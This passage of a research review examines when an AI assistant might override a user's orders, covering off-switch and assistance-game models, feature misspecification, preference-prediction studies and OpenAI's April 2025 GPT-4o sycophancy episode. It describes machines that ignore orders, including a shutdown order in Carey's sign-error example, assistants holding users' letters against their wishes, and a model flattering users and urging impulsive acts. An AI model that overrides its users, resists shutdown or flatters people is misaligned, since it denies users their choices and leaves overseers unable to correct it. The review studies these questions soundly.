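Milli and colleagues' central warning is about machines that have the wrong list of features. In their simulations, a machine that lacked some of the features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it would have with the right list, and its advantage could be negative. A machine with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still reached the maximum advantage, because it could learn to ignore them. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward giving a machine too many features.

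A machine that scores actions on only a few features can't account for some orders. Suppose an assistant scores when to send a letter only by how long the letter waits. A positive weight on waiting makes the longest delay best, and a negative weight makes sending at once best. No weight makes a one-hour delay the best choice, so the assistant will never follow an order to wait an hour.

A missing feature can also do harm when every order looks reasonable. Suppose holding an angry letter makes a user better off by 2 units, except that one letter in ten has a legal deadline, and holding that one makes her worse off by 8. With β at 2, and after many orders, the autonomy advantage per letter is:

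| Machine | From ordinary letters | From deadline letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a feature for deadlines | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.50 |
| Has no feature for deadlines | +0.48 | −0.79 | −0.30 |

The machine without the feature receives orders to hold 66 percent of the time and treats the rest as mistakes. Holding is better than sending by an average of 1 unit per letter, but her orders to send letters with deadlines are nearly always correct, and the machine ignores them.

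Milli and colleagues model only one person, so applying their results to machines acting at scale is an inference. A machine with the right features comes closer to its maximum advantage after a million orders than after ten. A machine that lacks the deadline feature does worse as orders accumulate. After one order it obeys and loses nothing, but it ends up holding every letter, and over 100 million letters it loses about 30 million units compared with obeying.

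The harm a wrong model does depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that even a small error in the model of human behavior, if an adversary picks it, can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the preferences grows only in proportion to the error in the model. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers machines that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, a machine that doesn't realize this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. Similarly, an assistant might infer that a user dislikes delays when she just never found the button for scheduling a letter. In the worst case, a machine can learn the opposite of what a person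 wants.

### Testing the model before relying on it

Milli and colleagues propose a burn-in period, during which the machine obeys every order and tests its model. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order were the only one it had ever received. A machine whose model has the right features would nearly always have obeyed, so if the share is clearly below 100 percent, the model is probably missing some features and the machine keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates. In simulations with a burn-in period of ten orders, the check improved the performance of machines with missing features and did not affect how well machines with the right features performed.

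The check catches only orders that no set of weights could explain. With one feature, only two of ten actions can ever be best, the one with the most of it and the one with the least, so the machine soon gets an order it can't explain. But if the machine has nine of the ten features, each of ten randomly drawn actions is best under some set of weights, so it would pass the check despite the missing feature. The machine that ignores deadlines would pass too, because with only two options, some set of weights can explain either order on its own.

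*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives another case where the check fails. Suppose a machine has a single label for a good action and a bad one, so it can't distinguish them. The person always orders the good action. The machine predicts the label correctly every time, so it passes the check, and then it performs the bad action forever. An assistant could make this mistake if it treated sending a letter and saving it as a draft as the same action.

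Other researchers have tried a more gradual check, in which a robot learns less from a correction that its features can't explain well. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this considerably reduced unintended learning. But *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) acknowledges that a wrong model may explain people's behavior fairly well, so that the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. It also notes that detecting such errors takes rich and varied data. A company with many users is more likely to have that data, especially if it tests the model on different kinds of users during a staged rollout.

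Carey's broader objection is that the guarantee of a nonnegative advantage disappears when the programmers make a mistake. In one of his examples, the machine has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it count a certain harm as a benefit. The harm is possible half the time. In 5 percent of cases, then, the machine ignores every order, including an order to shut down, and the person loses 50 units. This lowers her expected result by 2.5 units, more than the 2 she could gain at best. If the programmers force the machine to shut down when she tells it to, a cautious strategy gives her an expected 0.9 units.

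A forced shutdown can still fail if the machine avoids situations where the human could use it. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that would work even if the rest of the system were faulty and that the machine would have no incentive to avoid. For an assistant that holds back letters, the equivalent might be a "send anyway" button that works whatever the preference model predicts.

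### Asking before overriding

An assistant can also propose an override and let the user decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the machine off. Let U be the action's value to her and π(U) the probability that she approves it. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

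D = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If she is perfectly rational, she approves the action only when it is good for her, so D is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the letter example, at 85 percent confidence, holding the letter without asking is worth 0.5 units, while asking a rational user is worth 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 and asking a noisy user with β at 2 is worth 1.2. With the noisy user, the assistant should skip the question only if it is more than about 94 percent confident. This is the same figure as before because her refusal is as strong evidence as her order was.

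A machine that is certain what she wants has no reason to wait unless she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer him an off switch. For a noisy person and a normally distributed U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

D = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is the event that she reverses what the machine would otherwise have done, and π′ measures how strongly her approval depends on whether the action is good for her. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss if her answers were unrelated to U.

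This formula shows how pooling can go wrong. Suppose the benefit of holding a letter has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation σ of 1 across users, and β is 0.5. Asking a new user is then worth about 0.10 units more than holding her letter without asking. If a company with 100 million users wrongly treats its precise estimate of the mean as a precise estimate for each user, and sets σ to 0.1, asking appears to be worth 0.13 units less than holding the letter without asking, so the assistant stops asking.

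*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tested machines that had learned someone's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Across 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person, while machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a machine for a whole population of customers, and find that it serves them best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty than that makes the machine defer more but also makes it less useful.

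The machine may also know something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. The payoffs are:

| | Old code | Modern code |
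|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks, a rational user allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. So private information can justify acting without permission even when the user is rational. But if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, she can make every decision without lowering the average payoff. An assistant can usually tell a user why it expects her to regret a letter, though it would have more difficulty conveying everything it has learned from millions of other people.

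Two models extend this work. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the machine decides whether to defer and the person decides whether to override it, and each has information the other lacks. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, identifies "safety traps", in which an assistant keeps avoiding harm but the person never reaches her goal. An assistant that held back every draft of a resignation letter would create such a trap for someone who did want to leave her job.

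### One model for many people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that watches several people choose and then repeatedly takes one action on behalf of them all. Its losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is perfectly rational, whereas a machine serving one perfectly rational person learns her favorite option and loses nothing afterwards.

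Suppose one user gets 0.55 units if the assistant sends letters at once, and another gets 0.55 if it holds them. Each gets 0.45 if the assistant asks first and nothing if it does what the other prefers. Asking first is the best single policy, with an average of 0.45 against 0.275 for sending or holding. But rational users always choose their favorite, so the assistant never sees anyone choose to be asked. If it commits to sending or holding, it loses an average of 0.175 units per user in every round compared with asking first. Users who made occasional mistakes would reveal more, because they would sometimes pick their second choice.

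People with different preferences may also have a reason to mislead the machine. Fickinger and colleagues show that when people's choices matter mainly through their influence on a later policy, very few rules for choosing that policy give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. A deterministic rule of this kind must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. People have less reason to lie when lying reduces their own reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) proves that people's choices reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. A burn-in period makes lying less attractive in this way, because the assistant will, for example, send a letter even if the user ordered it only to influence the assistant's model.

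An assistant can serve each user differently instead of applying one compromise to everyone, but only if its model distinguishes between users. If a company fits one set of weights to everyone's orders, the user's identity is a missing feature. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tested this with 30 simulated users who had different preferences about how a robot should move. A single model trained on all their answers served them less well overall than models for smaller groups of similar users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, unless the data show who gave which answer, a broad class of standard methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary. A company with anonymous data may therefore be unable to find the σ its assistant needs to decide when to ask.

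A machine's strong beliefs based on other people can even leave a user with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires a block on the side, while the second allows a block on the side or on top equally well. Adding a block to the side therefore only doubles the odds that the person wants the first shape. A robot that began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape will still favor it, and nothing she can do will stop it from building the wrong one. If 70 percent of earlier users wanted the second shape and the robot starts from that figure, it will fail everyone in the other 30 percent.

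Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot interpret her move as a signal from someone who knows how it is likely to respond. A person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block on the side that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before. Their proof assumes nearly perfect rationality and covers only tasks where the person loses nothing by sending the signal. A user who writes "send it now, I know it's late" gives this kind of signal, and an assistant should treat it as stronger evidence than a bare order to send.

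## Experiments on predicting individual users' choices

Experiments only partly support the pooling argument. In most of them, a person's own past choices or answers improve predictions about that person much more than other people's do, although using both usually works best. In the study closest to an assistant's work, predictions were least accurate for sensitive data such as payment details and identity documents. People generally welcome a recommendation on a hard decision, but they resist assistants that act entirely on their own.

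### Predicting what people would let an agent share

An AI agent that books flights needs names, dates of birth and card numbers, but asking the user about every item would save them little effort. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict the user's answers. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions based on short scenarios, such as an agent that wants to give a tax tool their Social Security number. For each piece of data, they could tell the agent to always share it, share it but ask again next time, withhold it but ask again next time, or never share it.

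The researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. Participants gave those answers less than half the time. For data the task needed, they chose "always" about 34 percent of the time and "never" about 11 percent, and otherwise they wanted the agent to ask again. The accuracy figures therefore cover only decisions people were willing to hand over.

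The system used two kinds of data. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, read the user's earlier decisions along with her age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. Collaborative filtering, a method common in product recommendations, predicted her decisions from those of users who had decided similarly. Wu and colleagues tested the two separately and together:

| Data used | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when most confident | Share of requests covered when most confident |
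|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users' choices | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| The user's own history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Adding similar users' choices to the user's own history raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. It did more to protect privacy, cutting the share of refusals that the model mistook for permissions from 17.9 to 15.2 percent. Similar users' choices were also the better guide to which requests the system could safely decide alone, which supports the pooling argument. But collaborative filtering uses the user's own earlier decisions to find people like her, so this didn't test pooling without personal data.

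The researchers then varied how much of the user's history the combined system could see. One query can involve several pieces of data.

| Past queries from the user | Accuracy | Refusals mistaken for permissions | Permissions mistaken for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
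| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few queries added 10.8 points, and later ones added less. Without any history, the system did slightly worse than a rule of always sharing, which would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. But that rule would have exposed everything people wanted to withhold, while the system would have exposed about 31 percent of it.

### What a stricter threshold buys

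The 94.4 percent accuracy applies only to the 25.9 percent of requests where the model's reported confidence passed a cutoff of 0.91. The other 74.1 percent go back to the user.

Out of 1,000 requests, a system that decides everything gets about 149 wrong. With the stricter cutoff, it decides 259, gets about 15 of those wrong, and asks the user about the other 741. If the user answers every question correctly, the cutoff prevents one error for every five or six questions. About 82 percent of the questions are unnecessary, because the system would have decided correctly without asking. The stricter cutoff is worth having if a wrong decision is worse than five or six interruptions, which is likely for a passport number but not for a favorite film.

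Even at the strict setting, a system handling one request from each of 100 million users would decide about 26 million of those requests and get about 1.5 million wrong.

### Where the errors fall

Many of the remaining errors in this study clustered among certain users, whereas the pooling argument's third premise is that such errors are mostly idiosyncratic. Accuracy averaged 97.6 percent for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7 percent for the least predictable fifth. For one user, who shared data freely for travel and health but not for finance and shopping, predictions were correct only 49 percent of the time.

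Accuracy also varied by type of data, from 100 percent for hobbies and fitness goals to 71 percent for driver's license numbers, 64 percent for employment details and 59 percent for payment details. Participants disagreed strongly with each other about sharing the last three. When users were willing to share payment details, the model predicted a refusal 87.5 percent of the time. An agent with this flaw would keep failing at the checkout for people willing to share their payment details, and averaging over more of them would not reveal how their individual answers differ.

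Information about other users' choices sometimes made the language model's predictions worse. The recommendations from collaborative filtering were right 99.5 percent of the time for the most predictable users and 89.5 percent for the least predictable, and the model tended to follow the recommendations even when they were wrong. Wu and colleagues expect the recommendations to improve with data from a larger and more diverse group of users.

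A correct prediction can also repeat a user's mistake. Some scenarios included data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would share it too. The accuracy figures measure agreement with what participants said in imaginary scenarios, and nobody later asked them whether they were happy with the result.

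### Digital twins of survey respondents

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's new answers from their old ones.

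Accuracy here depends on how close the prediction is to the answer, so predicting 6 when someone chooses 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the predictions reflect differences between people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
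| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the ranking of people but didn't reliably improve accuracy beyond what facts such as age, income and politics provided. The twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to the real people's answers. The twins stayed close to the model's general picture of people even with a lot of evidence, unlike estimates from the earlier shrinkage formula.

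The twins also shared errors. Their average answer differed from the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Adding more twins with the same bias would not make the average more accurate.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

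| Prediction method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, with interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Qwen, with interview and survey | 69.0% |
| Qwen, with interview and survey, trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| Qwen, with demographics, trained on other participants | 62.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

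Training on other people's answers helped most when Qwen also had detailed information about the person, raising its accuracy by 6.2 points. With only demographics, the trained model was just 2.9 points better than guessing the most common answer.

The last row of the table shows that people answered about one question in five differently after only two weeks. If an assistant is considering overriding a user because its prediction disagrees with her request, either the prediction is wrong or she has changed her mind. Her latest request is usually better evidence of a change than anything she said in an old interview.

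The two studies' results may differ partly because Park and colleagues' survey asked about lasting attitudes, while Peng and colleagues often used unfamiliar material. The choice of model may matter too, though Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still found modest performance at best. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which used the same 500-question data, found that none of the alternative models it tested reliably beat a small one, GPT-5.4-nano, at predicting from the full transcript. A learned representation of each respondent was more consistent, so how a system condenses a person's record may matter as much as which model it uses.

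The benefit of personal information depends on the task. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested predictions of how people would rate health messages. Models without examples or a personal profile matched 24 to 39 percent of ratings, while digital twins reached the low to mid 40s. In Park and colleagues' experiments with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interviews and surveys didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with them, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 when guessing the sample mean. Training a model on other participants lowered the error to about 0.24, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

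These results should worry a company that wants to test an override on simulated users. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, both with people and with simulations of them. Even simulations that drew on interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If holding letters improved real users' ratings by 1 point, a simulation with that error would show an improvement of almost 5 points.

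### Families and patient preference predictors

When a patient is in a coma, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' choices. The studies gave 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates a total of 151 imaginary scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment such as ventilation. Patients stated their own choices, and surrogates independently tried to predict them.

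*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent, across studies that asked about treatment in imagined states of impaired thinking, such as permanent confusion.

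Knowing someone well may not be enough to predict their choices. The review with the 68 percent figure found no significant benefit from earlier conversations about treatment. But in one study from the dementia review, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. A specific conversation about the decision may help more than general familiarity. If so, an assistant with access to years of a user's email could still be bad at predicting whether she wants to resign.

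Researchers have proposed patient preference predictors, algorithms to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. One approach uses the preferences of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* instead proposes a model built from the patient's own data. It gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want treatment to continue. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that such decisions are especially hard when no treatment is medically best and the answer depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

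These algorithms should be judged against the accuracy of surrogates. If a predictor were right 72 percent of the time and relatives only 68 percent, using it would bring more patients the treatment they wanted. The comparison is harder for an AI assistant because its user can still speak for herself. The same 72 percent would also fall short of the 80 percent threshold in the resignation letter example. Success at predicting the choices of patients who can't speak for themselves is therefore weak evidence for overriding a user who can.

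### More users or more data about each user

Studies of chatbot preferences have produced different results on how much personal data improves predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found a clear gain from the shared part of their model but no reliable gain from the personal part. On one of their datasets, the shared part raised accuracy from about 64 to 67 percent, and it worked equally well for people outside the training data. Adjusting the model to a new user based on five of her choices made it 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared part alone. Personalization did not improve predictions even for users with at least 200 recorded choices.

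*P-GenRM* (2026) found much larger gains from a user's own choices. Its model predicted users' choices between chatbot answers with 59.8 percent accuracy when given one example from the user, 64.6 percent with two and 72.7 percent with three, but a fourth added nothing. Sorting users into 50 types and drawing on similar users raised accuracy to 74.3 percent, an increase about as large as the margin of uncertainty. Eldagla and colleagues assumed that a user's tastes are weights on a fixed set of features, whereas the *P-GenRM* model reasons about the examples in text, so it may detect patterns that their method can't represent.

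Data from more users can improve the shared part of a model even when most of the information about each user comes from that user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports better predictions when the training set includes more users and response pairs. Barreto and colleagues found that the advantage of their personalized model grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed.

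*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) trained standard recommendation methods on samples of between 100,000 and 100 million user actions from 11 datasets. The quality of the top ten recommendations usually kept improving as the samples grew, with no clear limit within that range. This is the best evidence here that pooling users' data continues to help at scale, though extra actions can mean more users, more data about each user, or both.

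The similarity of users also matters. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of online news, describes "local data network effects", in which data on other readers helps only if those readers are similar enough. The human editor got more clicks than the algorithm when there was little data about a reader or when news was breaking, and the benefit of additional data soon diminished. A resignation letter may be more like breaking news than like someone's usual reading, because it often follows an event that isn't in the user's record.

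In the recommender system described in *AgentWebRec* (Qiang and Zhang, 2026), a user's agent first searches her own record and consults the agents of similar users only if it finds too little. The system outperformed other recommenders on four datasets, and both kinds of data contributed. An assistant could follow the same order before deciding whether to question a request, so that other users' preferences would not outweigh a clear personal record.

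Streaming companies have tested recommendations on millions of people, but not overrides. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, 2025) estimates that Netflix would lose 12 percent of engagement if it replaced its recommender with one based on popularity, and 4 percent if it used an older method of finding patterns in viewers' choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, in which better recommendations increased total viewing and moved some of it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Viewers could ignore every suggestion, and the experiment did not measure whether they were glad afterwards about what they had watched.

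*Behavior Latticing* comes closer to testing whether people endorse what an assistant does for them. Its agent observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, and the participants then gave 140 ratings of proposed actions across 35 tasks. They judged that proposals based on the motivations the agent had inferred met their underlying needs better than the alternatives and were just as useful immediately. But they rated only proposals, and the agent had not replaced anything they had chosen. The study was also too small to detect a flaw that harms one user in a hundred. Live assistants collect ratings from far more people, though a rating given at the time may not match how the user feels a week later.

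### How people respond when an assistant takes over

People seem to distinguish between help and control. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 participants about 23 everyday scenarios involving assistants with different levels of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, the milder kind of intervention, but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even though they didn't always see it as reducing their own autonomy. Users may therefore object to an override for another reason, such as not trusting the result, and may also fail to notice when they have lost control.

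In *From Whether to How Much* (2025), a study of 272 people and 23 scenarios, Mihale-Wilson found that participants most often chose to delegate part of a task. Similarly, people answering Wu and colleagues' permission questions usually wanted the agent to ask again, though their answers varied by subject. They chose "always share" for 56 percent of entertainment data but only 22 percent of financial data. A company that asked users only whether they wanted an autonomous assistant would miss these differences.

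In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) found that people can also dislike being left to decide alone. They ran six experiments with 3,867 participants in all. In a typical one, participants imagined choosing between two medical procedures, neither objectively better. The doctor explained the risks and then either recommended a procedure or said the choice was the patient's. Participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more competent (5.08 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale) and more helpful. When another group compared the two doctors directly, 67.5 percent preferred the one who made a recommendation.

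Doctors did not anticipate this. In a pilot survey of 127 physicians, about half expected patients to prefer a doctor who withheld an opinion.

The researchers call a recommendation "paternalism", but the patient can still reject it, so it is not an override. They say they are not claiming that people want coercion. Their results favor an assistant that says "I would wait until morning" over one that only lists the pros and cons, but they don't support an assistant that refuses to send the letter.

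One experiment suggests a way to use pooled data while leaving the decision to the user. Some advisers described similar cases and what earlier clients had chosen. Advisers who did this and left the decision to the participant scored 5.25 for helpfulness, slightly above the 5.07 for advisers who made a recommendation without describing earlier cases. Advisers who described earlier cases and also made a recommendation scored highest, at 5.63.

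The final experiment used real choices with small stakes. Its 805 participants chose between two raffles with the help of a supposed expert who knew what earlier participants had picked and how they felt about it. On average, they rated the expert about the same whether or not the expert recommended a raffle. Those who found the choice difficult preferred a recommendation, while those who found it easy did not, and sometimes preferred not to get one. Learning how the raffle turned out didn't change this pattern. A user who has firmly decided to resign may therefore resent advice that an undecided user would appreciate.

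Relatives of incapacitated patients also distinguished between advice and control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of an algorithm that predicts the patient's wishes, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use it at all, because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

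## What approval data from deployed assistants measured

Feedback from millions of users showed what they liked at the time, but not always what they would have wanted on reflection. The two differed most clearly when people wanted reassurance, and collecting more of the same feedback would not have fixed this. Feedback worked better when users could already see that something had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

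On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. For example, it could have encouraged someone drafting an angry resignation letter.

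OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

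Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. They preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

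The warning came from employees who had spent time talking to the model and felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the favorable numbers over its testers' impressions.

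| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | It completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | It began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure could have affected many people. The rollout took two days, compared with five in Uber's sample schedule. The change to the model's standing instructions on Sunday night was quick but could have only a limited effect, because such instructions affect a model's answers less than training does.

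### A mistaken inference, not an override

In this episode, ChatGPT went along with users too readily, because OpenAI had inferred from their approval that the new version served them better. ChatGPT did not override anyone, but the episode matters for overrides because a company that blocks people's choices for their own good also has to infer what they want, often from the same kind of data.

The case counts against the pooling argument's premise that the remaining errors are mostly idiosyncratic. Users in the A/B tests did like the new version, and a test with a hundred times as many users would have measured that preference more precisely. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as a sycophancy score or a survey of the same users a week later. The ratings did not show whether users would still approve by then.

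Average approval can also hide rare but serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If an update badly harmed a group of that size, and all of them switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down while everyone else rated as before, ChatGPT's approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. A slight increase in other users' enjoyment would hide the drop.

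This case gives the systematic-error argument mixed support. One flaw did affect users everywhere, but OpenAI recognized it within two days of the full release and had withdrawn the update about two days after that. Because the company controlled every copy, it didn't have to persuade millions of people to change anything.

The flaw was also unusually easy to notice. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT told someone who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the business had potential. A bad override may be harder to recognize, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

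The rollback was also less complete than it first appeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, was a March update that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had included among those he called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Each version of a model combines many changes, so a company can't always undo a harmful change without losing useful ones. A rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done with the chatbot's encouragement.

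A single case can't establish that a few experts are a better guide than thousands of users. We know about these testers because they were right. To decide how much weight to give testers' unease, a company would need to know how often they felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in the future.

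Later models were less sycophantic. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. The results with real users are better evidence, because a model trained to lower its sycophancy score should do well on a test that measures the same thing.

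OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. These figures show that the models improved, but not whether the new release rules would have stopped the April update.

User feedback continued to favor a warmer model. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then made the model warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". Its announcement, quoted in a user's forum post called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

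Users also disagree about how much affirmation they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some had stopped trusting its feedback because it would validate any position. The flattery had convinced one user that a project would succeed. Others liked the affirmation, and one of them, a mental health professional, defended it. A single level of warmth will disappoint one of these groups. OpenAI now lets people choose among several personalities.

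OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company has also changed how it uses feedback, to rely less on immediate reactions, and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. That measure would not have revealed the April problem, since people who tried the flattering version came back more often.

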